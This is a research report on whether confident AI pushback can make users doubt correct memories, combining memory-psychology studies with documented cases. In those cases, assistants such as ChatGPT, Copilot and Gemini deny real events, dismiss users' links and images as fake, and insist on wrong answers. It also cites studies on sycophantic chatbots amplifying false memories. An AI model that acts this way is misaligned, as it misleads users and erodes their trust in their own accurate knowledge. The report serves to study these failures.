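# When confident AI pushback makes users doubt their own correct memories

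## What does it mean to doubt a correct memory?

What people remember of an event can change with what others tell them afterwards. Psychologists have studied this for most of a century, usually with human witnesses, interviewers and accomplices. AI assistants now talk to people in some of the same ways, and sometimes tell a user that what they just said is wrong. This report calls that pushback, and calls it persistent when the assistant repeats the claim after the user objects. Often the user is wrong and the pushback is useful. The harder case is when the user witnessed the event and remembers it correctly, but an assistant that did not witness it firmly denies their account.

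Suppose a colleague tells a user on a call that a draft is due on the 14th. A week later, the user asks an assistant to plan her work back from the 14th, and it replies that the deadline is the 24th. She objects that she heard her colleague say the 14th, but the assistant answers just as firmly that the colleague said the 24th. Her memory is correct, but she can't prove it because nobody wrote the date down or recorded the call.

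### Four things that can happen to her

She may say she agrees without changing her mind. She types "fine, the 24th" because she wants her plan, and then puts the 14th in her own calendar.

A user may lose confidence in a correct memory without changing her answer. An hour ago she was very sure the date was the 14th. She still says the 14th if someone asks, but now she would rather check first.

She may stop believing that the call went as she remembers it. She still remembers the colleague's voice saying "the 14th" as clearly as ever, but now she thinks she must have misheard or mixed it up with another project.

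Or she may come to remember the 24th. When she thinks back to the call, she remembers the colleague saying "the 24th", and it feels like something she heard.

Nobody could reliably tell from the chat log which of these had happened. People also don't all go through them in order, since a person can change her answer while her confidence stays the same, or the reverse. Only the last one should be called something like "overwriting", and even then it is disputed whether the old memory is gone or just hard to retrieve.

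In the example, when the draft is due and what the colleague said are separate questions. The deadline might have moved since the call, so an assistant with access to a newer project plan could be right about the due date and wrong about the conversation. The user could then sensibly accept the 24th as the deadline without doubting her memory at all. Her memory of the call is firsthand, meaning it is a memory of something she saw, heard or did. An assistant may well have better information than its user about facts that anyone can learn from others, such as a due date in a plan, but it has at best indirect evidence of what a colleague said in an unrecorded call.

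Studies differ in which of the four outcomes they can detect, and this causes much confusion. In a typical laboratory test of memory conformity (a change in one person's memory report towards what someone else says about the same event), participants choose between two answers. *Side- and similarity-biases during confidence conformity* explains that researchers count a participant as conforming if she drops her original choice for her partner's. This count doesn't distinguish a user who agrees out of politeness from one who now remembers hearing "the 24th". To detect a change in confidence, researchers have to ask about it separately.

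How often people follow a partner's answers and how much they trust their own memory are separate measures, and they can give different results. In *In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI*, Allan, Oren and colleagues (2021) showed people household scenes and then tested their memory, displaying a partner's answer before participants gave their own. Some participants believed the partner was an image-recognition AI, and others believed it was a person. In the first experiment, participants followed both kinds of partner about as much. But those with the AI rated their own memory as less reliable, relative to their partner, than those with the human did, even though both partners were right exactly half the time. Measuring only their answers would have missed this difference. It mostly disappeared in a second experiment, where each of the partner's answers came with a stated likelihood.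 The partner gave an answer but did not argue for it, so the study tested something much milder than pushback.

One way to tell whether someone is merely being polite is to remove the pressure and ask again later. In *Following the Crowd*, a brain-imaging experiment, participants learned of a group's false recollections of something they had themselves witnessed. Many conformed, even when their first memory had been strong and accurate. Some of the resulting errors were temporary and others lasted. Stronger activity in the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, and stronger coupling between it and the hippocampus, which is central to memory, predicted only the lasting errors. Politeness doesn't easily explain an error that persists after the pressure is gone, but the person might have a new memory or only a new belief about what happened.

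### Remembering and believing

*On the persuadability of memory* (Nash, Wheeler and Hope, 2015) cites a survey in which almost two-thirds of American respondents thought memory works like a video recording. If memory did work that way, the assistant could change what the user says about the call but not her memory of it.

Memory researchers describe remembering as reconstruction, which is prone to distortion and falls short of a verbatim record (Brown, Kouri and Hirst, *Memory's Malleability*, 2012). When the user thinks back to the call, she rebuilds it from whatever is available: a trace of the colleague's voice, a sense of how long drafts usually take, what she has heard about the deadline since, and now the assistant's "24th".

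Whether the user mistakes the AI's "the 24th" for part of the call depends on source monitoring, which is how people work out where a remembered detail came from. *Monitoring what is real* explains that memories carry no label naming their source, so people infer it from features such as sound, colour, place and the mental effort involved. Someone who remembers a news story with sounds but no pictures will probably conclude that it came from the radio. By the same reasoning, the user should remember "the 24th" as text on a screen and "the 14th" as a voice. But if she tries to work out how she could have been wrong by imagining her colleague saying "the 24th", then that date has a voice in her memory too. According to Nash and colleagues, errors become more likely when an invented event is rich in the sort of detail real memories have, and when the person judges it on weak grounds. This is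 a plausible route from pushback to a changed memory, but it has yet to be measured.

Most of the confusion about "changed memories" comes from treating recollection and belief in occurrence as the same thing, though psychologists separate them. *Sub-types of nonbelieved memories reveal differential outcomes of challenges to memories* (Scoboria, Nash and Mazzoni, 2016) defines recollection as a mental re-creation of how a past experience looked, where it took place and how it unfolded, joined to a sense of living through it again. Belief in occurrence is the judgement that the event really happened. People usually have both for the same event, but they can have one without the other. Most people are sure their first birthday party took place, though nobody remembers it. In a nonbelieved memory, a person still recollects an event but no longer thinks it happened. The standard example is the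 psychologist Jean Piaget, who vividly remembered someone trying to kidnap him as a small child and went on "remembering" it after he learned, years later, that his nanny had made the story up.

*Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* (Clark, Nash and colleagues, 2012) reports the same split between belief and memory in a laboratory experiment. Twenty people copied a series of simple actions, such as saluting or clapping. Two days later they watched a doctored video that seemed to show them performing two actions they had never done. They then rated, on separate eight-point scales, how strongly they remembered each action and how strongly they believed they had performed it. About four hours later the researchers told them which clips were fake and asked again. Average belief in the fake actions fell from 5.93 to 2.63, level with belief in actions that had never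 been suggested to them. Memory ratings fell less, from 5.78 to 3.73, and stayed clearly above those for the unsuggested actions.

In that experiment, the memories were false and the people correcting them were right, which is the reverse of the deadline case. Scoboria, Otgaar and Mazzoni, in *Defending and reducing belief in memories*, came closer by challenging participants' correct memories of actions they had performed. Some participants defended their belief and others reduced it. These challenges also came from people rather than an AI. In this literature, what other people say generally changes belief much more easily than it changes recollection. If AI pushback affects people similarly, it should be more common for users to stop believing in "the 14th" while still remembering hearing it than to start remembering "the 24th".

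*The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* (Zhang, Otgaar and colleagues, 2025) summarises a scheme by the psychologist Hartmut Blank that helps to show where each outcome arises. In Blank's scheme, remembering starts when something calls up a memory trace. The person then checks what has come to mind against everything else she has to go on, including photographs and other people's accounts, and arrives at a belief. Finally, she decides whether and how to report that belief. A user who says she was wrong without believing it has changed only her report. If she loses confidence in the memory or stops believing it, the change happens during the checking. If she comes to remember the 24th, the change is in what first comes to mind.

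Blank reasonably regards the checking as normal and healthy, since memory is fallible and other people are often right. A user who never reconsidered would cause problems for her colleagues. How much weight she gives to outside information depends partly on what Zhang and colleagues call memory distrust, a sceptical view of one's own memory. In earlier work that they review, people high in memory distrust reported nonbelieved memories more often. In the deadline case, this healthy process goes wrong because the assistant sounds like a source of evidence about the call but isn't one.

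### Two reasons for giving way

People also have different motives for going along with someone who contradicts them. The usual terms for these, informational and normative influence, come from Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Under informational influence, a person treats what someone else says as evidence about reality and changes her answer because she thinks the other person is probably right. Under normative influence, she changes it to meet the other person's expectations or avoid the social consequences of disagreeing, and she may not believe the new answer.

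Deutsch and Gerard were reworking an experiment by Solomon Asch. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) had 123 students say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth after a group of accomplices had all given the same wrong answer. The students went along with the group in 36.8% of these judgements, while people judging without such pressure made errors less than 1% of the time. With a single opponent, the figure was 3.6%. In interviews, some of those who yielded most said they had quickly decided that they were wrong, while others said they had not wanted to spoil the results.

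Asch's 3.6% error rate against a single opponent may understate the risk with an assistant, because his students could see the lines, whereas a user trying to remember last week's call has nothing to look at. Deutsch and Gerard tested the effect of memory by removing the lines before anyone answered. Face to face with the accomplices, students who had not already committed to an answer then made 4.08 errors on average, compared with 3.00 when the lines stayed in view. The researchers also had students answer by pressing a button behind a partition, which removed most of the embarrassment. Average errors across the two versions of the task combined fell from 7.08 to 5.92. They would probably have fallen further if students had been giving way purely to save face, although some had not understood that their answers were anonymous.

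The stakes also affect whether people yield. *Online misinformation can distort witnesses' memories* describes an experiment in which some participants thought they were helping with a pilot study, while others thought that police and courts would use the data and that the most accurate participants would win money. Twice as many people yielded to misinformation in the pilot group. Presumably many of the additional people who yielded knew the misinformation was wrong. The user who types "fine, the 24th" may likewise know that the AI is wrong, and she might not give in if the date were going into a contract.

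### Three things a machine can do

In the cases so far, the assistant contradicts a user who is right. Machines can also mislead people about the past in two less obvious ways, and much of the available evidence is about those.

An assistant can introduce a false detail, for example by asking a user who hasn't mentioned any date whether she would like reminders ahead of "the deadline your colleague set for the 24th". It can also agree with a mistake, as when the user misremembers the date as the 24th and the assistant tells her that she is quite right. Such agreement is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy.

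In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a silent video of a shop robbery. Most then answered 25 questions about it, five of which contained something false. One question was about a security camera where the robbers dropped off their car, though the robbers had arrived on foot. Some participants got the questions from a scripted chatbot that didn't comment on their answers. Others got them from a chatbot built on a language model and instructed to agree with and reinforce their answers. In a test straight afterwards, participants who had used the scripted chatbot gave false answers on 26.8% of the five critical points, compared with 36.4% for those who had used the agreeable one and 10.8% for people who had not been asked such questions beforehand.

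These are sizeable effects on memory of something people had seen minutes earlier. But neither chatbot told anyone that a correct memory was wrong, and participants' confidence in their true memories did not differ significantly between the groups.

Open contradiction differs from a detail buried in a question, which a person can accept without noticing any conflict. The user in the deadline case knows what is in dispute, so she can compare the two dates and hold to her own. But her opponent also answers her objections, which the robbery witnesses did not face. It isn't obvious which of these differences matters more, and figures on slipped-in details can't be used to tell.

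*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) did test an assistant that argued against people who were right. In one experiment, it always argued for a wrong answer to the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. When it could argue in conversation, it persuaded participants 42% of the time. But the questions were puzzles in physics, probability and logic, along with some matters of fact. Someone who has reasoned her way to an answer may have good reason to drop it when she hears a better-sounding argument. The user with the deadline heard the date, the 14th, rather than reasoning her way to it, and an argument about what her colleague is likely to have said doesn't bear on that in quite the same way.

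## Do AI assistants contradict users who are right?

AI assistants do contradict users who are right, and in several documented cases they continued after the user objected. The best-known case happened on 3 January 2026, the day US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours after the raid, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT and three other AI services why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. "That didn't happen," ChatGPT replied, according to extracts from Wired in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. It said Maduro was still in power and blamed the "confusion" on causes such as sensational headlines. Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied the capture and suggested that such claims came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly, according to the AI critic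 Gary Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. Both wrong replies explained why the user was supposedly mistaken, which may be harder to dismiss than a bare denial.

Four months later, on 2 May, Coleman (2026) complained on a Microsoft forum, in *CoPilot giving repeated false information about US capture of Maduro*, that Copilot was still calling the capture fake news. When he gave it links and screenshots from The New York Times and the US defence department, it answered that the sites weren't real. When he pasted in an account from Claude, it replied that a model must have made it up. This is one user's report, but it describes persistent pushback because Copilot rejected new evidence each time he offered it.

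Google's Gemini 3 also disputed the date. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model on 17 November 2025, a day before its release, it refused to accept that the year was 2025. When Karpathy showed it articles and images from that year, it called them fakes, accused him of generating them with AI, and listed supposed giveaways in genuine pictures. He later realised that he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once it could search, the model accepted the date and apologised, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

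The most recent case involved spelling rather than news. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video posted by the content creator Husk on 13 September 2026. Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's there are in "seventeen". It said three, spelled out the word with all four e's, and said three again. After several rounds it said "Alright", but when Husk asked whether it now agreed, it answered, "No, it's still three."

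The voice mode had also told Husk that it ran on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied to the video, saying it ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1. That model can delegate to more powerful ones but hadn't done so here. Husk asked why a user's repeated objections wouldn't make it delegate, and the employee conceded this was a "good point".

### Where the mistakes come from

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its training cut-off. For the version of ChatGPT that Wired used, that was September 2024, when Maduro was in office, so the model had no information about the raid. That alone doesn't explain why it denied the raid, because a model could in principle allow for events after its cut-off. But models are poor at identifying where their knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a study of training cut-offs, found that some give too early a date for their own cut-off while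 inventing events from long after the real one.

Most assistants can make up for an old cut-off by searching the web, but in this failure they don't. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT Wired's question again on 5 January, and it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. In CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), the Tow Center concludes that the fault lay in how the system decides when to search. Searching takes time and money, so an automated router decides whether a question needs it, and it can get this wrong. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which led it to use less computing on the answer.

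Marcus places more of the blame on the models, which he says are inevitably stuck in the past, and he suspects that OpenAI's staff patched this answer within hours. He may be right about the patch, but Claude and Gemini also have training cut-offs, and they answered correctly at nine in the morning. The Tow Center's explanation also fits the other cases better. Karpathy's Gemini had no access to its search tool, and Husk's voice assistant didn't use the stronger model available to it.

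A model that lacks a fact and doesn't look it up can still decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) measures how often models guess instead, using factual questions that they are allowed to skip. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and abstentions. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) put this rate at 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

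A model can have a low rate without answering many questions correctly. In later results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, answering 67% of the questions correctly. High accuracy doesn't prevent guessing either. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model in April, but its rate was 86%.

GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right. Its hallucination rate of 86% applies only to the other 43%, so it gave a wrong answer to about 37% of all the questions. The test measures how often a model makes confident errors that could later lead to an argument with a user, but it doesn't include a user for the model to contradict.

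One possible reason a model repeats an error after the user objects is that it is more confident in answers it gave itself. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The same answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when it appeared as their own reply, depending on how confidence was measured. The gap was much smaller for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, at under 3 points on two of the three measures.

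Some models also discount evidence because it comes from the user. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, gave four small open models a note containing the evidence they needed to correct a wrong answer. All four corrected themselves less often when the note began "I think" than when it began "Here is a reference note". Qwen3-8B's correction rate fell from 53.7% to 40.0%. Larger models may discount users' evidence less. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four frontier models and found that most changed their answers nearly as much in response to a user's report of a lookup tool's output as to the output itself. On that evidence, Copilot's refusal to accept Coleman's links looks unusual.

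### Training a model not to give in

People tend to rate agreement highly, so a model trained on their ratings learns to agree, and it will often drop a correct answer as soon as a user questions it. This gives developers a good reason to train models to keep their answers under pressure, but doing so only helps when the model's answer is right.

Ma and colleagues tried this remedy by training their models to prefer replies that stuck to a correct answer when a user disputed it. On a fact-checking dataset, the training lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate of giving in by 33 points, but it also lowered the model's rate of accepting a valid reference note by 54 points. This side effect was common in their results, but on questions about obscure people and things, the same training made the model less likely to give in and about 10 points more likely to accept good evidence.

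Other ways of suppressing sycophancy have similar side effects. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3 8B to make it less agreeable. The model stopped agreeing with almost any opinion a user offered, as intended, but its agreement with plainly true statements, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 20%. Shapira and colleagues gave models written instructions not to defer to the user, and in open models they also adjusted internal activity. These measures also made models less willing to accept claims from sources described as reliable, although the instructions mentioned only the user.

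One precaution against overcorrection is to train on users who are right as well as users who are wrong. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) balanced its training examples this way so that the model wouldn't learn to "always disagree". It is unknown whether overcorrection played any part in the disputes over Maduro or "seventeen". Search failures and bad guesses are enough to explain how those disputes began, and a general reluctance to change answers might explain why they went on so long.

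### How often it happens

AI assistants seem to rarely dispute a correct statement unprompted. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models on requests for recommendations, some of which rested on a false premise. The models wrongly found fault with 24 of 4,400 valid requests, or 0.55%, and missed about half of the false premises. Users may not notice even the corrections that models do make. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models often word corrections indirectly and surround them with affirmative phrases. So far, these results suggest that assistants are much too accommodating.

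A model that has already given a wrong answer, however, often fails to correct it when the user rightly objects. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) had small open models answer multiple-choice questions and then challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Across the five tests in which models had room for a full reply, they abandoned between 4% and 20% of their right answers and failed to correct between 50% and 66% of their wrong ones.

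That comparison is a little unfair because the challenge gave the models no reason to change their answers. They also did worse when they had to keep their replies short. Qwen3-4B corrected 43% of its wrong answers when its replies could run to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, but only 12% when the limit was 96 tokens. A voice assistant that gives short replies might fail to correct its mistakes for the same reason, though Lee didn't test one.

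Results for frontier models are similar. Shapira and colleagues had a user assert an answer that conflicted with the model's own. The user was right on half of the questions and the model was right on the other half. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. Opus 5 was less sycophantic, but even if it switched only when the user was right, it must have rejected at least 58% of the users' correct answers. It adopted answers from sources described as reliable only slightly more often, 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

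Models do much better when the user points to a specific mistake that is fairly easy to see. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) planted errors in written responses and had a simulated user object to them. Gemini 3 Flash fixed about 91% of the errors with this feedback and 82% without it, so it could evidently find most of them alone. The user in the deadline example has no visible mistake to point to, so her position is closer to that of Lee's challenger.

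Models also sometimes fail to confirm that a user holds a belief she has just stated, a mistake that bears more directly on memory. A user who says "I believe the deadline is the 14th" may be wrong about the deadline, but she is right that she believes it. *Belief in the Machine* (2024), the first version of work that Suzgun and colleagues published in 2025, tested whether models can make this distinction. The test states a belief and then asks, in effect, "Do I believe this?" The correct answer is always yes. When the belief was false, models answered correctly 54.4% of the time if it was the user's and 80.7% if it was someone else's.

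Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, repeated the test on ten newer open models with 18 different phrasings. The phrasing "I vaguely remember" produced the widest gap, with models 50 points less accurate when the remembered claim was false than when it was true. They confirmed that the user vaguely remembered a false claim only 33% of the time. They seem to have checked the claim instead of answering the question. When the researchers told them not to check facts, the figure rose to 62%.

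These were one-line prompts about general facts, not memories of events. But an assistant would be making much the same mistake if it relied on a project plan to decide what the colleague said on the call.

### What the users made of it

None of the recorded disputes involved a private memory like that. Coleman could look up the news, Karpathy could look at a calendar, and Husk could count the letters. They also had no doubt that the assistant was wrong. Coleman wrote that Copilot's denials were "troubling and shook my confidence in [the assistant]". In That Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026) reproduces in full a long dispute with ChatGPT about Maduro and the New York politician Zohran Mamdani, as possible evidence against the machine. These cases show that assistants sometimes contradict correct users at length, but none includes a user who came to doubt a correct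 memory.

These posts aren't a fair sample, however, because people post about an argument with a chatbot when they are sure they were right. Users who decided they had misremembered would have nothing to complain about, and nobody has counted them.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) comes closest to a count. It examined how people respond when an assistant challenges them, and used another AI model to judge whether each challenge was correct. Real users pushed back against 19.3% of the correct challenges and 23.8% of the incorrect ones. The figures were 14% and 27% when a second model, which only moderately agreed with the first, judged a sample of 150 challenges. By either model's judgments, about three-quarters of the people whom an assistant wrongly contradicted did not push back. Many of them may have ignored the challenge or checked elsewhere, and some may have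 believed it.

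## Does wrong information replace a true memory or only change the answer?

The people in those disputes never took a memory test, so nobody knows whether the wrong contradictions changed what they remembered. Psychologists have studied that question since the 1970s with a simpler experiment. They show people an event, slip a wrong detail into a later question or written summary, and then test their memory. People who receive the wrong detail usually do worse on the test, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. These experiments differ from AI pushback because nobody argues with the participants, but they are the best evidence on what can happen to the memory itself.

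Few doubt that the misinformation effect is real, but researchers disagree about what causes it. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 480 studies with 59,079 participants, puts its average size at 0.735 standard deviations. At that size, a typical misled person would score below about three-quarters of a control group, though results vary widely between studies.

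### The stop sign and the yield sign

*Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978) reports the best-known version. In it, 195 students saw 30 slides of a red Datsun stopping at a corner, turning right and knocking down a pedestrian. The sign at the corner was a stop sign for half the students and a yield sign for the rest. They then answered 20 questions, and the 17th was whether another car had passed the Datsun while it waited at the stop sign. In the other version of the question it was a yield sign, and about half of the students got the version with the wrong sign.

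Twenty minutes later, the students saw pairs of slides and tried to pick the one in each pair that they had seen before. When the earlier question had named the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% when it had named the wrong one. Guessing would have given 50%.

Some of that gap comes from the help the first group received. In a second experiment, 30 of the 90 students got a question that didn't mention a sign. Of these, 19 chose correctly, compared with 13 of the 30 who had read about the wrong sign. The wrong hint therefore lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points compared with no hint.

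The researchers checked whether the misled students remembered the right sign and had just gone along with the questionnaire. They explained the purpose of the study and asked the students which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the seventeen misled students who had chosen the wrong slide, only two now said that they had seen one sign and read about the other.

A recent replication suggests that part of the effect comes from people going along with the wrong information. In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) showed online participants a car accident made in the video game Grand Theft Auto, and in a later session gave them statements from supposed fellow witnesses. People who read about the wrong sign were less accurate, as in the 1978 study. In a second study, participants chose from four answers and bet points on how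 sure they were, which gave them a reason to report what they really remembered. The effect shrank but didn't disappear.

The effect also depends on timing. In another of the 1978 experiments, with 648 students, Loftus and colleagues varied when the misleading question came. When it came straight after the slides, 46% of misled students chose the right sign in tests held between 20 minutes and a week later, compared with 31.5% when it came just before the test. Loftus and colleagues suggested that a weaker memory is easier to alter. But many of these students may have had no memory of the sign left to alter, because after two days even students given no hint were only guessing.

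Others may never have taken in the sign. Loftus and colleagues had 90 more students fill in a diagram of the scene right after the slides. When the diagram showed the car near the corner, 60% of those who had seen the stop sign drew or named it correctly, as did 52% of those who had seen the yield sign. So at least half of the students had the sign in memory to begin with. The researchers acknowledged that they could not tell whether the wrong sign had altered that memory or was only competing with it.

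### How accuracy can fall when nobody forgets

In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza published *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events*, which argued that such results can occur without harm to memory. In their experiments, people saw slides of a maintenance man stealing from an office. One slide showed a tool, such as a hammer, and a written account of the theft then called it a screwdriver. In the usual test, people choose between the hammer and the screwdriver.

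Suppose 100 people see the hammer and read an account that doesn't name the tool. At the test, 40 of them remember the hammer. The other 60 never noticed it or have forgotten it, so they guess. Thirty of them guess right, which brings the group's score to 70%.

Suppose that another 100 people read about a screwdriver. Again, 40 remember the hammer and choose it. Of the other 60, 30 remember the screwdriver from the account and have no reason to doubt it, so they choose wrongly. The remaining 30 guess, and 15 are right. This group scores only 55%, although nobody in it has lost a memory of the hammer.

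McCloskey and Zaragoza solved this by removing the screwdriver from the test and having people choose between the hammer and a wrench, which had appeared in neither the slides nor the account. The 30 people who would have chosen the screwdriver must now guess, like everyone else who doesn't remember the hammer, so both groups should score 70%. If the misleading account had harmed people's memories of the hammer, the misled group would score lower on this test too. The table also shows a case in which 10 of the 40 people who would have remembered the hammer no longer can.

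| Group of 100 people | Choice of hammer or screwdriver | Choice of hammer or wrench |
|---|---|---|
| Not misled | 70% correct | 70% correct |
| Misled, and nobody loses the hammer | 55% correct | 70% correct |
| Misled, and 10 people lose the hammer | 47.5% correct | 65% correct |

McCloskey and Zaragoza ran six experiments with this modified test and found no significant difference between the groups in any of them. With the standard test, the same materials produced the usual drop in accuracy. They concluded that there was no evidence that misleading information impairs memory of the original event.

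Their figures leave some room for doubt. In *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect*, Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994) list the scores from all six experiments, which average 74.5% for people who had not been misled and 71.5% for those who had. The misled group did worse in four of the six. Payne and colleagues also point out that the modified test can show only half of any harm, since half of the people who lose the memory will still guess correctly. This is why a loss for 10 people lowers the score in the table by only five points, a drop that a small experiment could easily miss.

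### Evidence that some memories do suffer

To get around this problem, Payne and colleagues pooled 44 comparisons that used the modified test. Only 14 had found a significant effect on their own. Across all 44, though, misled people scored 71.7% and the others 75.8%, a difference too consistent to put down to chance. If people either remember a detail or guess, as in the example above, about 52 in 100 would normally have remembered the detail and about 43 in 100 did so after misinformation, so roughly one memory in six had become unavailable.

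The drop was larger in studies where people remembered the event well, as expected, since people can't lose a memory they never formed. It was also larger after a delay. In the figures Payne and colleagues list, it averages about seven points when the test came at least a day after the event and under three when everything happened in one session. People also remembered more overall in the studies with long delays, so it's hard to say which factor matters. Researchers may also have been reluctant to publish experiments in which misled people did better, which would exaggerate the average drop.

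Another criticism is that people can pass the modified test without remembering what they saw. Someone who is sure there was no wrench will choose the hammer by elimination. Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, therefore asked about each possibility separately. They showed 72 students McCloskey and Zaragoza's slides and then gave them an account that changed some details. For example, the slides showed a can of Coke, but the account mentioned a can of 7-Up. The students then judged whether statements about Coke, 7-Up and a third brand, Sunkist, were true or false.

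Students recognised the original drink 65% of the time when the account named no brand, but only 43% of the time when it named a wrong one. When misled, they accepted the wrong brand 62% of the time. They were about as confident in those errors as in the correct answers they gave when not misled.

McCloskey and Zaragoza objected that some students might remember only the 7-Up from the account, assume there was a single can, and so deny having seen a Coke. Tversky and Tuchin replied that the office was cluttered enough to hold two cans. Their data are stronger evidence against the objection. Students who reasoned this way would also have denied seeing the Sunkist, so misled students should have rejected it more often than the others, but both groups rejected it 76% of the time.

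Robert Belli (1989) had independently run a similar experiment, asking only one question about each item. Tversky and Tuchin report that he also found that misled people remembered the original detail much less well.

Neither experiment completely rules out the possibility that some people remembered the right detail but trusted the written account more. In *Misleading Suggestions Can Impair Eyewitnesses' Ability to Remember Event Details* (1990), D. Stephen Lindsay addressed this by telling people before the test that the account was wrong about the tested details. This is called an opposition test because anyone who remembered reading about a screwdriver, for example, had a reason not to report it. People rarely claimed to have seen the suggested details when the account was easy to tell apart from the slides, but they often did when it was hard to tell apart, despite the instruction. In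 both cases they recalled fewer of the real details than people do without misinformation.

In *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments*, Belli, Lindsay and colleagues (1994) told 72 students that the written account contained some errors and asked them to write down every version of each detail they could remember, so they had no reason to choose between the original detail and the account's version. The students recalled the original detail 36.8% of the time when the account had contradicted it, compared with 47.2% when it had not.

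Guessing might explain this gap, because students with no second version to write down might guess more often. To check, the researchers gave the same test to 36 people whose slides had left out the critical details. These people would have guessed correctly 7.8% of the time on uncontradicted items and 2.8% on contradicted ones, which could account for about half of the gap. But when the researchers looked only at eight details for which guessing made no difference, students were still correct more often on uncontradicted items (49.0%) than on contradicted ones (36.5%).

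### Is the true memory still there?

These results leave at least four possible explanations for a wrong answer, with different consequences for the user who heard her colleague say "the 14th".

One possibility is that the assistant's "24th" only fills a gap in the user's memory. If she still remembers the correct date, the 14th, when the assistant contradicts her, she might accept the 24th because she trusts the assistant, but her memory should be unharmed. However, she may have forgotten the 14th within a week of hearing it. The 24th would then fill the gap, and an admission of the mistake might not bring her memory back, because ordinary forgetting caused the loss.

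Source confusion would leave her with both dates in memory, but she would wrongly think her colleague had said "the 24th". She should be able to recover the truth by asking herself where each date came from. Some people end up in roughly this position. In Tversky and Tuchin's experiment, misled students said they had seen both brands 19% of the time, about twice as often as students accepted both the real brand and a new one. When Belli and colleagues asked students for every version, the students wrote down 9.4% of their wrong details twice, meaning they thought they had both seen and read about them.

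In blocked retrieval, the 24th comes to mind so easily that she stops searching before she gets to the 14th. Her memory of the 14th survives, and she should be able to recover it if something rules out the 24th or takes her back to the call, such as hearing her colleague's voice again. This explanation fits the lower recall that Belli and colleagues found, and it also explains why the modified test shows so little effect. With no screwdriver on offer, people may keep searching until they find the hammer. Belli and colleagues cite a supporting experiment in which misled people took longer than others to choose the right answer on the modified test.

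The last possibility is that the assistant's claim has changed the stored memory, so that no reminder can bring back the 14th. This is overwriting in the strict sense, and it's very hard to test, because a person who fails to recover a memory might still have recovered it with a better reminder. If she does recover it, it was never overwritten, but that is little evidence about anyone else's memory. Tversky and Tuchin thought the matter couldn't be settled with the tools of the time.

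In a third study, Wiechert and colleagues reversed the order, presenting the misleading version before the true one. If people report misinformation because it is more active in memory, it should mislead them in either order, but if newer information blocks or overwrites older information, people should now report the true version. The misinformation effect disappeared, which favours blocking or overwriting but doesn't show which of the two is responsible. The researchers also caution that the change of order might itself explain the result.

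Blocking and source confusion have more direct support than overwriting. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* reports that warning people after they have received misinformation reduces the misinformation effect, and it's hard to see how a warning could restore a memory that no longer exists. But some of the improvement may come from people distrusting the wrong answer and guessing. The same meta-analysis suggests that the misinformation effect may be several related effects. If so, two users could give the same wrong date for different reasons, and only one of them might be able to remember the right date later.

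### Hidden errors and open disagreement

Unlike the user with the deadline, most people in these experiments don't notice that they have been contradicted. In Tversky and Tuchin's study, only three students said they noticed a discrepancy, and just one of them had found a difference between the slides and the written account.

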